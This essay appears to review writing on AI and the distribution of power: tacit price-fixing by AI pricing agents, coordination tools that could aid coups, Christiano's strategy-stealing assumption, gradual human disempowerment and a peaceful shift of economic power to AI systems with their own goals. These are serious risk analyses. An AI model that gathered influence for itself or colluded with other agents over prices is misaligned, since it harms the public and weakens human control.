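The speed of AI pricing agents is one reason to expect more shops to keep prices high, since a shop gains little by lowering its prices if its rival's agent responds quickly. Suppose two shops each make 50 a month while both charge high prices. If one undercuts the other, it makes 90 a month until its rival responds, after which both make 20. Over a year, a shop earns 600 if both keep prices high. Undercutting earns it 660 if the rival takes six months to respond, but only about 242 if the rival responds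 the next day.

This is hard to prosecute, because American competition law generally requires an agreement between the firms. It is also hard for customers to counter using their own agents. An agent can find the cheapest shop, but that won't help much if every shop charges 20 per cent too much.

### Coup plots and future people

Forethought warns that confidential tools could help people plan coups. An officer who wants to overthrow the government can't safely ask his colleagues to join him, since any of them might report him. A confidential tool could collect conditional pledges and reveal the names only when enough officers had signed. Almost the same tool would help workers start a strike. Large conspiracies are now difficult to organise, which protects even dictators' opponents, and the tool would remove that protection.

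People who aren't born yet can't take part in any deal. Suppose the data centre and its neighbours agree to cool it with groundwater and share the 20 this saves. Everyone who signs is better off, but in fifty years the wells run dry and the people who live there lose 50. Some deals like this never happen because bargaining is expensive, so making bargaining cheaper can leave future people worse off.

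A court could appoint a delegate for people not yet born, but somebody alive today would have to write its instructions, and the delegate would have nothing to offer or withhold in negotiations. It could protect the groundwater only if the law gave it a veto, which present voters could take away.

### Building only some of the tools

Forethought says that because of these dangers, it prefers work on "defense-favoured" coordination tools to faster progress on all coordination tools. It thinks careful developers can choose designs that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone do harm, but it isn't yet confident which designs those are.

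One way to choose between tools is to look at what currently stops each group from cooperating. The public struggles because it is large and its members have little time. Price-fixers and plotters are usually few, and their main problem is staying secret. A tool that lets thousands of people discuss a proposal in the open therefore helps the public more, while one that lets a few people make secret commitments helps plotters more. Forethought's examples roughly fit this. It sees little potential for misuse in transparent group discussions, or in widely available tools that find weaknesses in an organisation's rules.

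Secrecy can't always be the dividing line, because people need privacy. Forethought sketches a service that would introduce people who want similar things. Companies and governments could use it for surveillance if it revealed users' wishes widely, but criminals could use it to find one another if it kept everything private. Forethought hasn't found a good way to prevent both.

It is more hopeful about using AI to check public institutions. In Forethought's design, an AI system would compare an institution's public statements with its internal records and report serious contradictions without publishing the records. Such reports could have sooner exposed the British Post Office scandal, in which the Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. But the institution might tamper with its records, and the more ambitious versions would probably need new laws requiring it to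 hand them over.

Another reason Forethought gives for starting now is that these tools are so useful that somebody will build them anyway. That reasoning could excuse building almost anything, and it is convincing only where early developers can influence later versions, for example by setting a standard that others adopt. Forethought also expects that, without deliberate effort, expensive tools may mainly help wealthy users while cooperation across whole societies falls behind.

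### Would equally good AI preserve people's share?

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) discusses an idea that would support the hopeful view if true. The name comes from games such as noughts and crosses. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. The two players can't both win, so the second player can't have a sure way to win.

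Applied loosely to AI, the assumption is that people with equally capable AI on their side could use any plan that an AI system with its own goals could use to gain influence. If these people started with 99 per cent of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence. They wouldn't need to know yet what they want to do with it, because their AI could gather money, knowledge and security, which are useful for almost any purpose.

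A common objection is that an AI that defers to its user even when the user is mistaken will lose to an AI that has no user. Christiano replies that the user would also want to stay informed and in control, so a good AI would serve these wishes instead of following every hasty instruction. This would make the AI more competitive, but it would also give the AI more freedom to decide what the user really wants.

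A bigger problem with the assumption, as a defence against gradual disempowerment, is that it concerns the resources people have when the competition begins, and most people's main resource is their work. Suppose wages are 60 per cent of a country's income and the rest goes to owners of capital. The poorer half of the population earns a quarter of the wages and owns 2 per cent of the capital, so it gets about 16 per cent of all income. If AI takes over the work and all income goes to owners of capital, the poorer half's share falls to 2 per cent, and that is the share perfect agents could then help it keep.

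People also have living costs, which slow the growth of their wealth. Suppose human owners and AI-run firms both earn 10 per cent a year on their wealth, but people spend 3 percentage points of this while the firms reinvest everything. Firms that started with 1 per cent of the wealth would own half of it after about 166 years. This is slow enough for people to notice and respond, so living costs alone are a minor threat.

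Insecure property is a more serious problem. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a government takes a woman's shares, the chance that she still has them after 50 years is about 36 per cent. Her agent can't protect her with a contract, because no court could force the government to honour it. Krier, who takes this difficulty from the economist Daron Acemoglu, replies that open records would make theft by the state politically damaging, and that AI could audit officials automatically. But theft damages a government politically only if somebody can vote it out, strike or refuse its orders. Once it needs neither people's taxes nor their work, an accurate public record of what it took may not restrain it.

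Some critics of the disempowerment argument expect shareholders, directors and governments to use AI advisers to check that companies still serve them, and to go to court when one doesn't. If a few companies escaped control, they would take only part of the world's resources with them. This is a good reason to think that some people would keep a lot of influence, but not much reason to think that people who own no shares would.

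Finally, people might give their influence away voluntarily, as *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* predicts. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* notes that people's wishes may also change, because culture will no longer have to keep them productive once AI does the work. Someone who grows up with AI companions and AI-made entertainment might decide that voting is a waste of time. A loyal agent would respect her decision, and she would lose her influence.

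### When a responsive government follows bad changes

If culture can change in harmful ways, giving individuals more power over the state could make things worse. Kulveit and colleagues warned about this weakness of direct democracy.

Krier imagines agents that know their users' views on policy and vote or negotiate for them continuously. Suppose a persuasive AI campaign raises support for a law from 45 to 55 per cent, and support falls back to 46 per cent within a year, much as AI's effects on opinions faded in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Agents that voted every week would pass the law in the first month, while a parliament that took 18 months to act would never pass it. The agents might repeal the law a year later, but not if it had closed a newspaper or changed who could vote.

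A simple remedy is to require two votes a year apart for anything hard to reverse. Krier likewise wants some rules, such as basic property rights, to stay fixed while others, such as parking rules, remain open to negotiation. But delay works against one reason for strengthening democracy, which was to let it keep up with a faster economy. A government could act quickly on decisions it can easily undo and slowly on the rest, though people would still have to agree on which decisions belong in each group.

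Agents could also help their users resist manipulation, for example by pointing out that a video is fake or that a campaign has told different voters different things. This works only if people want such warnings, and a user who enjoys the campaign's videos may tell her agent to stop flagging them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* argues that such scenarios underestimate how people respond to change. In them, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although history is full of movements and countermovements. People also act on what they expect to happen. Customers who believe their bank will fail withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. Similarly, fear of losing influence to AI could make people organise long before they lost it.

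This is a good objection to the idea that disempowerment is inevitable, and resistance would be most effective early on, while firms still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. But the paper predicts serious social conflict as well as peaceful reform, and a movement can fail or demand the wrong thing. Neighbours can use their influence to drive a data centre and its noise out of their town, but they gain no more say over the economy if it moves to the next town and replaces just as many workers.

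### If human power declined peacefully

Some people think a decline in human power need not be bad. They point to European aristocrats, who lost most of their power as industry grew. Many of them still lived comfortably, and most other people became better off. Similarly, AI systems with their own goals might come to own most of the economy and still trade peacefully with people, who would live off savings, investments and welfare as pensioners do today.

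Rapid growth would make a smaller share easier to accept. If everyone's wealth doubled every year, a person with half as much as her neighbour would only be a year behind him. This applies only to things the economy can make more of, such as medicines, and not to land by the sea or seats in a parliament. If a richer bidder wanted the same house as her, she would still lose it, however fast her own wealth grew.

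Part of the disagreement is moral. If AI systems can have lives that go well or badly, their interests count too, and a transfer of power to them could be good overall even if people lost by it. But if they have no experiences, they would not benefit from it. Nobody knows which is true, which is a reason to keep any transfer reversible.

The comparison with aristocrats is reassuring about prosperity but not about security. Some aristocracies lost their land, and sometimes their lives, in revolutions. Those that did well often gave up power in stages, while they could still negotiate the terms. Pensioners are safer than people without leverage would be, because they can vote and younger voters expect to grow old. AI systems won't become human, so they would not have that reason to protect the people who depended on them.
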